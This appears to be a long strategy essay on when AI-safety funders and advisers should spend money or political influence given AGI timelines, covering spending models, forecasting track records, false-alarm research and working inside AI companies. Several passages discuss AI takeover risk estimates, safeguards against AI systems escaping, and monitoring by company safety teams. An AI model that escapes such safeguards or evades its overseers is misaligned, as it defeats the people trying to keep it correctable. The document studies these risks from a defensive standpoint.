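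Betting on short timelines makes sense when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. Under these conditions, a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 may still do best to spend heavily now. This is probably because it could afford little influence by 2050 however much it saved, so its money does more good if AGI comes early. These conditions fit politics better than technical research, since research alone can't make a government adopt its findings.

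Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a signal that AGI will arrive after a known, short time. A funder that could spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months had a 36 percent better chance of success than one without an alarm. If it could spend 20 percent over a full year, its chance was 56 percent better. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which surprised them. This may be because the influence a funder already has makes its last-minute spending more effective.

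In this model, money spent on influence after the alarm achieves little on its own. The exponent on influence spending drops from 0.2 to 0.1 at that point, so doubling the yield takes about a thousand times as much money. Cook and Corlouer thought that companies close to AGI might resist outside influence, though frightened people might look for trustworthy organisations to follow. The model's alarm is never false and gives the exact date, so the 36 and 56 percent figures are probably too high for any real warning.

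### Buying influence and using it

In the main model, a funder buys influence, some of it decays, and whatever is left when AGI arrives improves the outcome. This helps a funder decide when to pay for lobbyists, but it doesn't help an adviser decide when to ask a minister for a large favour, because the model leaves out the possibility of using influence up.

The model also assumes that influence cannot change the date AGI arrives, though changing that date is one of the main reasons people want political capital. Cook and Corlouer thought any delay would be too small to matter much, particularly if AGI came early. The release OpenAI scrapped in 2026 suggests that staff can cause at least short delays.

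Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the adviser's decision. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can draw on this stock to produce immediate help, such as favours from AI developers or policymakers. They call this "crunching". The help decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, a half-life of about 1.4 years, so favours obtained too early are of little use when AGI arrives.

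When the median forecast for AGI was 2040 or 2050, the best policy was to use no more than about 3 percent of the stock a year at first. When the median was 2030, the best policy was to use 5 to 10 percent. The heaviest use came after the most likely year for AGI, because the stock was still growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling.

This result favours patience, but it depends on assuming that the stock grows by 40 percent a year at first and by 20 percent eventually. A movement that recruits quickly might grow that fast, but one person's political capital probably doesn't, judging by the evidence from presidents and lobbyists. In the model, AGI also had almost no chance of arriving within the first few years. Cook and Corlouer say that any real chance of this would mean people should use their capacity faster at the start.

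### How much a change of mind should matter

New forecasts come out every few months, and a funder could revise its plans each time. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) asked how much the funder would gain by doing so. He imagined a funder undecided between a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. The later date was then the median on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions.

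A funder that went from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one, and changed its spending to match, improved its chance of success by 35 to 40 percent. The opposite change improved it by about 20 percent. A change in confidence of less than 10 percentage points, or from 40 to 60 percent, brought little or no gain.

A funder who gives both forecasts even odds is already preparing for both. Its combined forecast has a median of 2030, with a quarter of the probability before 2026 and a quarter after 2041. Raising its confidence in the short forecast to 75 percent moves the median only to 2028. In the main model, however, a small change can sometimes shift the best schedule sharply towards early spending.

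Cook concluded that people already convinced of short timelines have the most to gain from checking them, especially if they are giving up chances to build skills or savings. An adviser who considers the two forecasts equally likely doesn't have that reason to delay a decision until the next forecast appears. Cook added that funders were spending so little that even medium timelines justified spending more.

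Michael Dickens built an earlier, simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, a funder spends money only on research and chooses a spending rate once a decade. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain. If the research falls short, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder benefits from whatever money it has left. With a median AGI date of about 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3 percent a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5 percent in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards. With a median a century away, it was zero for fifty years and then about 1 percent.

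Dickens therefore agrees with Cook and Corlouer about the direction of the effect but finds much lower spending rates. One likely reason is that his model places value on leftover money. In an earlier version that did not, the funder spent far faster, in some conditions using its whole budget at once. The earlier version fits influence over AI better, because influence is worth little once the irreversible decisions have been made. Influence also earns no interest, which removes the funder's main reason to wait.

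A reader asked Dickens how the model would apply to people's work instead of money. He replied with an example in which recruiting and training people yielded 20 percent a year, the median date was 2050, and the field began with 1 percent of the capacity it needed. The best plan in that example was to only build capacity until 2050, and then put about 30 percent of each decade's work into research. As in the "crunch" model, waiting is worthwhile because resources grow in the meantime.

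### How much more influence must achieve later

A person who already has influence can use a simpler test. The figures that follow are an original illustration and come from none of these models. Suppose an adviser's influence decays at Cook and Corlouer's rate of 0.25 a year. Suppose also that each year carries a risk of 0.10 that she loses her position or succumbs to capture. The second number is purely an assumption. After t years she can expect to have a share e^(−0.35t) of her influence left, so holding pays only if a unit of influence will by then achieve more than

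e^(0.35t)

times as much as it would today. That is 1.4 times after one year, 2.0 after two, 5.8 after five and 33 after ten.

If she doesn't know when the critical period will come, she should average the shares of her influence that she would have left at each possible date. With even odds on two years and ten, she would have 50 percent left after two years and 3 percent after ten. The average is 26 percent, so to break even, influence must be worth 3.8 times as much in the critical period as it is now. About 94 percent of the influence she can expect to have left comes from the two-year case, so the case for saving it depends almost entirely on the critical period coming soon. If she has only a 50 percent chance of recognising the critical period when it comes, the break-even doubles to 7.6.

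The break-even is very sensitive to the decay rate. Over two years, Cook's range of decay rates gives break-evens from 1.6 to almost 500. The upper figure seems far too high for a working relationship, but it may be right for the attention that follows a dramatic resignation.

Influence can also come back. The adviser's ordinary work may earn her new influence every year, whatever she does with the old. She will have this new influence either way, so the break-even doesn't change, but spending becomes less final. Suppose her work normally replaces exactly what decays. If she spends all her influence today but keeps her job, she will recover 39 percent of her former influence in two years and 92 percent in ten.

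The break-even falls if the adviser can prevent her influence from decaying. If she meets her contacts regularly and finds new ones as they leave, she might lose nothing to decay and face only the yearly risk of 0.10. The break-even rises if using influence restores part of it, as when a warning proves right. If half of what she uses comes back at once, she gives up less by acting now, so the later opportunity has to be twice as good as it otherwise would to justify waiting.

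| Time until the critical period | Break-even if nothing comes back | If upkeep prevents all decay | If half of what she uses comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 5.8 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 10 years | 33 | 2.7 | 66 |
| Even odds on 2 and 10 years | 3.8 | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The kind of influence and the kind of request therefore matter about as much as the date of the critical period. An adviser who can maintain her relationships with little effort has good reason to wait five years before drawing on them, if she expects the later decision to matter at least twice as much as the current one. Someone who gains credibility when her warnings prove right has little reason to hold them back.

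### Why a near critical period helps some people more than others

Short timelines make it easier to keep existing influence and harder to build more. Suppose a newcomer to government gains the same amount of influence every year, and her influence decays at a rate of 0.25 per year. She will have 22 percent of the most she could reach after one year, 39 percent after two and 71 percent after five. More money would not speed this up much if returns diminish as steeply as Cook and Corlouer assumed.

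An official with ten years of contacts can reasonably wait to use them on a decision two years away that she expects to matter three times as much as today's. A graduate who starts a slow government career to influence the same decision probably won't have enough influence in time. The graduate might achieve more by working for the official, or by taking a job that gives her some say immediately.

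But influence takes time to work. If a law takes two years to go from first draft to taking effect, an official who wants it in force when a critical period begins two years from now has to start now. The only influence she can save for the critical period is the kind that works quickly, such as the trust of someone who decides on releases at an AI company.

If timelines are short, a funder should spend faster, but an adviser has a reason to save her influence. The funder's money has no effect until it is turned into research or influence, which takes years. The adviser already has influence and only has to preserve it until she needs it.

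### Forecasts that disagree by twenty years

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrived in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. By July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published the same month, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. These dates refer to different milestones, and some come from scenarios while others are medians, but the group's expectations clearly moved by several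 years in each direction within about fifteen months.

In July 2026, Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The site's median for AGI was 2040 when Cook and Corlouer looked it up in October 2022. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later medians of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

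New evidence has not settled the disagreement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which reports the estimate, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away.

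In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts overstate what AI can do outside tests. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which show it completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He finds that at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they describe, because METR's findings concern Anthropic, which Naam mostly leaves out because it has not released data of the same quality.

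These dates lead to very different advice. With the same decay and risk as before, the break-even is 2.0 for a critical period at the end of 2028, about two years away, and 8.2 for one in October 2032, about six years away. For 2050 it is more than 3,000, and no realistic difference in stakes could justify saving influence for that long. Someone who accepts the institute's dates should use her influence now, preferably to get something durable, such as a law.

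A median date, however, leaves out the chance of an early arrival, which matters most for anyone holding influence. Suppose an official gives a 10 percent chance to a critical period in two years and otherwise expects it in 2050. Her break-even falls from more than 3,000 to about 20, almost entirely because of the 10 percent. She should therefore ask how likely the critical period is to arrive in the next two or three years. Two forecasters with the same median may disagree widely about that probability.

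The dates in Cook and Corlouer's table also need adjusting, because their 2030 median was eight years away when they published. In late 2026, Metaculus's 2032 forecast is only six years away. A funder who trusts Metaculus today therefore has less time than any case in the table assumes, and should start from the first column's rates of 25 to 35 percent.

### What greater political will would be worth

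The break-even calculation shows how much more valuable later influence has to be, but not how valuable it will be. The closest thing to an estimate is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* by Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He describes five situations with different levels of political will to prevent an AI takeover, and estimates the risk of takeover in each.

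In Plan A, which has the most political will, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is only a small team inside the company with a limited share of its computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody is trying. Greenblatt put the risk at 7 percent in Plan A, 45 percent in Plan D and 75 percent in Plan E. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent and left Plan D at about 45, so moving from D to A now removes 26 percentage points of risk instead of 38.

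By these numbers, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.26 points. Shifting one point from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 0.30 points, if the older figure for Plan E still holds. Having a small team with some say inside a company may therefore reduce risk about as much as going from there to an international agreement, which is a much larger step. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. These staff can use their influence now, before any treaty is possible.

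Influence over governments may be worth more later. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, explains that in AI 2040 the American presidential election of 2028 is mainly about AI, and the next administration adopts one of the plans in 2029. That decision is a little over two years away, so saving influence for it is worthwhile if the influence will achieve more than about 2.2 times as much then as it would today. An adviser who expects to be close to the new president could easily believe it will, but one whose contacts all belong to the current administration might have no influence left by then.

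Greenblatt's estimates are one forecaster's judgements about whole situations, and they don't show how far any one person could move the world from one situation to another. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind the scenario gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

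The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the scenario very implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Someone who shares his doubts may expect AI decisions in 2029 to matter no more than today's. The ratio of later stakes to present ones would then be at most one, which is below every break-even ratio in the table, so that person should use their influence now.

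## Earning credibility through predictions

If a safety researcher predicts in January what AI systems will be able to do by December, officials can check her judgement before they have to decide whether to believe a more serious warning.

### How much a correct prediction is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a forecaster is well informed. Well-informed forecasters are right 80 percent of the time, and others are right 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that she is well informed by

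P(result if informed) / P(result if not informed)

The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each correct prediction multiplies them by 0.8/0.4, or 2, so three in a row raise the odds to 2, a probability of 67 percent. Each wrong prediction multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, or one third, so one miss after the three hits cuts the official's belief to 40 percent.

These numbers are invented, and a miss changes the official's belief that the forecaster is well informed more than a hit does only because well-informed forecasters find these predictions fairly easy. If informed forecasters are right 30 percent of the time and others only 5 percent, a single hit raises that belief from 20 to 60 percent, while a miss lowers it only to 16. If almost anyone would get the prediction right, with rates of 95 and 90 percent, a hit adds less than one percentage point and a miss subtracts nine.

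The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. If all three follow from one trend and would have failed together, they count as one hit, and the official should stop at 33 percent. She should also ask how she heard of this forecaster, because among a hundred uninformed people who each make three such predictions, about six will get all three right, and those six are the most likely to mention their predictions.

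### Trust when the informant might lie

A forecaster can also be well informed and dishonest. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an informant. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the listener can tell which only from the informant's actions. A friend always gives accurate and valuable information. An enemy does the same for a while to keep the listener's trust, then lies when enough is at stake. The lie exposes him, so he can exploit that trust only once.

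In simplified form, the enemy lies when

g > δV

where g is what he gains from one successful lie today, V is the value of still being believed afterwards, and δ, a number below one, is how much he cares about the future. A long record of accuracy reassures the listener only while V is large. If both sides expect the next decision about AI to be the last important one, the enemy has little future trust to protect, and the listener has more reason for suspicion than at any earlier time. Credibility that someone saves for a critical period may therefore count for less when it begins, unless she can also show her evidence.

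Someone who gives honest warnings loses credibility only when a warning proves false or when nobody can check it. Frauds and people who know little have good reason to prefer claims that nobody can check, so people who often make such claims look less credible. A successful warning can also be impossible to check. If a company delays a release because a researcher objected, nobody finds out what the model would have done.

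*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) studies what happens when the rewards for a good reputation rise and fall. In each period, an agent either continues a costly good behaviour or quits permanently. A strong agent always continues. A weak agent continues only while the benefit to her outweighs the cost, and the benefit is greater when the rewards are high and her reputation is already good. In one of the paper's examples, an oil company funds green projects and may drop them when the oil price falls.

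If observers believe with probability p that the agent is strong, and expect a weak agent to quit with probability R, then seeing her continue raises their belief to

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − R))

When the stakes are high, even a weak agent would continue, so R is zero and observers learn nothing. When the stakes are low enough that a weak agent would quit half the time, observers who see the agent continue raise their estimate of the chance that she is strong from 20 percent to 33 percent. In equilibrium, her reputation improves only when the stakes reach a new low and she continues. By this reasoning, people who kept working on AI safety in 2025, when governments had lost interest, showed more commitment than those who started during the alarm of autumn 2026.

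Gryglewicz and Kolb also describe an online seller who may take a buyer's money and send nothing. In this example, higher stakes make cheating more tempting. A dishonest seller cheats when an order is worth more than any she has filled before, so a seller's reputation improves only when she delivers such an order, and smaller sales after that add nothing. A researcher who has correctly predicted ten benchmark scores may similarly have shown that she is competent, but not that she would tell the truth about a release worth billions to her employer. She would show that by saying something accurate and against her own interest when the stakes are that high.

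In both models, listeners reason perfectly and lies are discovered immediately. Real officials forget who predicted what, and they may distrust someone because of her allies. The models are most useful for showing which kinds of accuracy ought to persuade a careful listener.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has one of the best-known forecasting records. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of the next five years. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected AI revenue to cover training costs by 2023 and the United States to restrict chip sales to China in 2024, though the restrictions came in 2022. He also expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on having them run for longer, in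 groups that check one another's work, which is a fair description of today's AI agents. He was too optimistic about how quickly companies could build new chip factories.

Kokotajlo and Collier did this grading in a conversation, without scoring rules, and Kokotajlo admitted that some of his predictions were too vague to judge. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was more systematic. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85 percent.

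The people who made these predictions also graded them, and their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, or 84 percent using the median. They preferred the lower, category-based figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 104 percent of the pace in their forecasting model but 66 percent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Their score for how much AI speeds up research was 17 percent. One of them said in a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts that this score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

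Outsiders have graded some other forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses the major predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, in which he expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was plainly too fast, and *2025 in AI predictions* judges it mostly false.

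Established panels have more often erred by underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

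A less formal group did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited through X and a newsletter, answered a survey about AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
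| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |
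| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Predicting next year's benchmarks correctly is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about when a critical period will come, and even weaker evidence that they are right about what will happen in it.

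### Forecasts of harm

People who warn about AI mostly want others to believe them about harm, but their record of predicting harm is worse and harder to judge. Kokotajlo's largest error in 2021 was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet by 2026, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about this, though he remained unsure how much influence automated accounts have, since the people who run them don't publish their results.

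Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Those in the survey expected models to give novices little useful help with biological or chemical weapons, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in another study. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. They later cited xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample.

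Harm is harder to predict than capabilities because it depends on what people choose to do with them. A model may be able to write convincing propaganda years before anyone finds it worthwhile to use the model that way on a large scale. A forecaster who predicts the capability correctly but assumes harm will follow at once will tend to warn too early.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of a premature warning. That February the company described the language model but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused it of hype from the beginning. OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution under uncertainty, so the absence of harm does not prove the decision wrong. But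 the company did not say how likely misuse was, and many people remembered only that it had called a weak model too dangerous to release.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed in those six months, but the letter had not predicted one. Its signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and no event in 2023 could have settled that question. Opponents can call the letter a false alarm, and supporters can reply that it was early, particularly since the heads of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown in 2026. The signatories could have avoided part of this dispute by naming events they expected if the companies carried on.

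Warnings about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are similarly unresolved. Some researchers argued in 2023 that releasing such models would help people make biological weapons. No biological attack aided by such a model has become public, but few of the warnings included a date, and if the chance of an attack is small each year, one would probably not have happened yet.

### What tornado warnings show about false alarms

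Nobody seems to have measured how much these episodes damaged credibility. The best evidence on false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so the weather service could not save lives by warning of more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

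Casualties are only an indirect sign of whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked households within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but they did not seem to know that their counties had more of them. Almost two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict what people did. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result, since most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

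Later findings were mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and protective action. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would respond to the next one. In one severe case, the mayor of Carnation, Washington, drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded by mistake, and by his account in Nautilus nobody else came.

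False alarms probably do some damage, then, but people tolerate far more of them than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Much of this tolerance may not extend to AI. Tornadoes are familiar, each warning resolves within an hour or so, and sheltering takes a household little effort. Officials who act on an AI warning may impose large costs on powerful companies, which will remind everyone of the false alarm if nothing happens. The weather service also issues so many warnings that it has plenty of correct ones to offset the false alarms, whereas someone warning of an unprecedented catastrophe has none. On the other hand, officials can ask a researcher why she was wrong, while households rarely get to question a forecaster. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed distinguished between mistaken warnings that were still justified and those that were not.

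### Giving a probability with the warning

Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid some false alarms. A precaution that sacrifices C to prevent a loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. If a delay does a twentieth as much harm as the disaster it might prevent, people should delay at any risk above 5 percent, and close to that threshold about nineteen warnings in twenty will be false.

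Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how to word warnings. Students played a hundred rounds in which they either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Different groups saw the probability of the loss, a flat recommendation, both, or neither. Flat recommendations were better at keeping players to the choice that was usually right, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should, because players lost faith in recommendations that had turned out wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each. A warning about AI should include a probability, since it normally asks people to depart from what they were going to do.

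Other experiments had similar results. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change their decisions, but adding a probability to the forecast improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students repeated updates on approaching tornadoes and found that trust was highest when the forecasts gave a percentage. The participants were students playing for points, money or course credit, and a minister under pressure from a company may respond differently.

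Stating a probability limits the damage from each false alarm but doesn't remove it. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance of a serious AI disaster this year, while the official expects an uninformed person to say 2 percent. A quiet year lowers the official's belief that she is well informed from 20 percent to about 19 percent. If she repeats the forecast every year, ten quiet years lower it to about 10 percent.

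### Whether accuracy has brought access

Few documented cases show someone gaining a say in decisions by being right, and in the clearest ones the access came too early for accuracy to explain it. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after his 2021 essay, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By then, almost none of his predictions for 2023 to 2026 could have come true. The company more likely valued how he reasoned, or already knew him. The job also restricted what he could say in public, and the sequel he had promised did not appear until after he left in 2024.

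Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read that sequel, AI 2027, though this doesn't mean he acted on it. The scenario had come out only a month earlier, before its predictions could be checked. But Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had held up well, and admirers cited them as a reason to take the new scenario seriously, so his record may have helped it reach Vance.

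Accuracy seems to help most with people who already follow forecasts, such as journalists, researchers and other forecasters. An official who has never heard of a forecaster won't know her record, so the forecaster may still need a colleague or adviser to vouch for her. A good record gives that person evidence to cite.

### Making predictions that others can check

A researcher who wants her predictions to build credibility should give each one a date and a probability. The claim "This company's models are becoming dangerous" is too vague to be proved wrong. A checkable version would be "There is a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2027 an outside investigator will confirm that one of this company's models caused more than $100 million in damage," which an official could also use to judge how worried to be. In each of five areas, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names one task that AI has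 about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance.

She should also write down in advance what will count as right, and what happens if the measure fails. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April, so the question had no answer. OpenAI also audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent had faulty tests, so forecasters who overestimated the scores may have been less wrong about AI than they appeared. A second measure, or a named person with authority to decide, protects against both dropped and faulty measures. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

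Publishing the misses makes the hits believable, since it shows that the forecaster did not select them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions in public and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. A hit rate of 48 percent sounds poor, but without stated probabilities nobody can tell whether those were bold predictions or careless ones. The Brier score solves this by averaging

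(p − o)²

over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 30 percent to an event that did not happen scores 0.09, and someone who gave it 90 percent scores 0.81.

When a warning turns out to be wrong, the forecaster should explain why before her opponents do. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run warning systems, advises telling the public the reasons for every false alarm. Where possible, someone outside her circle should grade her predictions, because even careful forecasters have to make choices that affect their scores. If she expects a critical period within two or three years, she should choose questions that resolve within months, so officials can see the results before they have to decide whether to trust her.

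## Taking positions in AI companies without being captured

An employee of an AI company can sometimes act on her own warnings, by writing the monitoring software or refusing to approve a test, while a forecaster outside the company has to persuade someone else to act. But the company pays the employee and decides what she gets to see, and many of her friends may work there. She may gradually come to serve the company she joined to influence, and this may feel to her like learning how things really work.

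### What a few insiders could do

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) argues for working even at a careless company. Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, imagines a developer that is in a great hurry and doesn't take seriously the risk that its AI systems will work against it. Ten employees do, but they have little political capital and keep their jobs only because letting them get on with their work is easier than firing them. He thinks they could still substantially reduce the danger.

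The ten could gather evidence of risk to persuade their colleagues, install safeguards against an AI system escaping, and try to produce a model that people could trust with further safety work. Their safeguards would have to use few resources and could not make anyone else's job harder, because colleagues would then remove them. Shlegeris therefore favours methods whose complexity only one team has to handle. He expects far more people with these concerns to work outside the company than inside it, so outsiders could invent and refine the techniques, and the ten could install them.

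Readers disputed how much the ten could do. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. Ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1 percent by head count, but one commenter put the figure nearer 0.3 percent because the company would value their work less than other teams' work. The commenter also thought that almost every useful safeguard would change other employees' work, with a partial exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact.

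Shlegeris's 3 percent seems optimistic given Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). A company that cares much less about safety would probably use less, and the 3 percent is a share of all the company's computing power, not just the part used for research.

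Even a small effect could matter, since in older estimates Greenblatt put the risk of takeover 30 percentage points lower with a small safety team than with almost nobody trying. But ten safety researchers picked at random might achieve little. In the discussion, a defender of the idea agreed that some would need drive and political skill uncommon in the field.

The value of a job also depends on who else works there. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where he expects many others to install reasonable safeguards anyway. The most useful jobs may also be the least pleasant, since he says most people he knows who left leading companies over a lack of caution did so mainly because they found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better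 elsewhere.

### How companies change the people inside them

Equity gives employees a personal reason to hope that nothing stops the next release. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) expects the listing to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most holders have to keep many of their shares for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who owned $10 million of shares and sold $1 million of them on the first day would lose $900,000 if she then issued a public warning that lowered the price by a tenth.

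Selling early makes an employee more independent, but it can be expensive. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic let people who had been there for at least two years sell up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million each. The company was worth $61.5 billion then and later listed at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times as much, though each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones. Anyone who sold in 2025 to be freer to speak gave up a large gain, and her colleagues will remember that when they get the same chance.

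The hope of a job can influence people before a company has paid them anything. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied American patent examiners who later went to work for firms whose applications they had handled. They granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which is hard to explain by the examiners' familiarity with one applicant. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The agency also issued patents that attracted fewer citations as a result, a sign of lower quality.

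The study is observational, and patents are very different from AI safety. The hope of another job can also make people work harder, which may be why the congressional staff produced more legislation before they became lobbyists. But a government evaluator who tests a company's models and would like to work there next year has much the same incentive as the examiners, even if the company never mentions a job.

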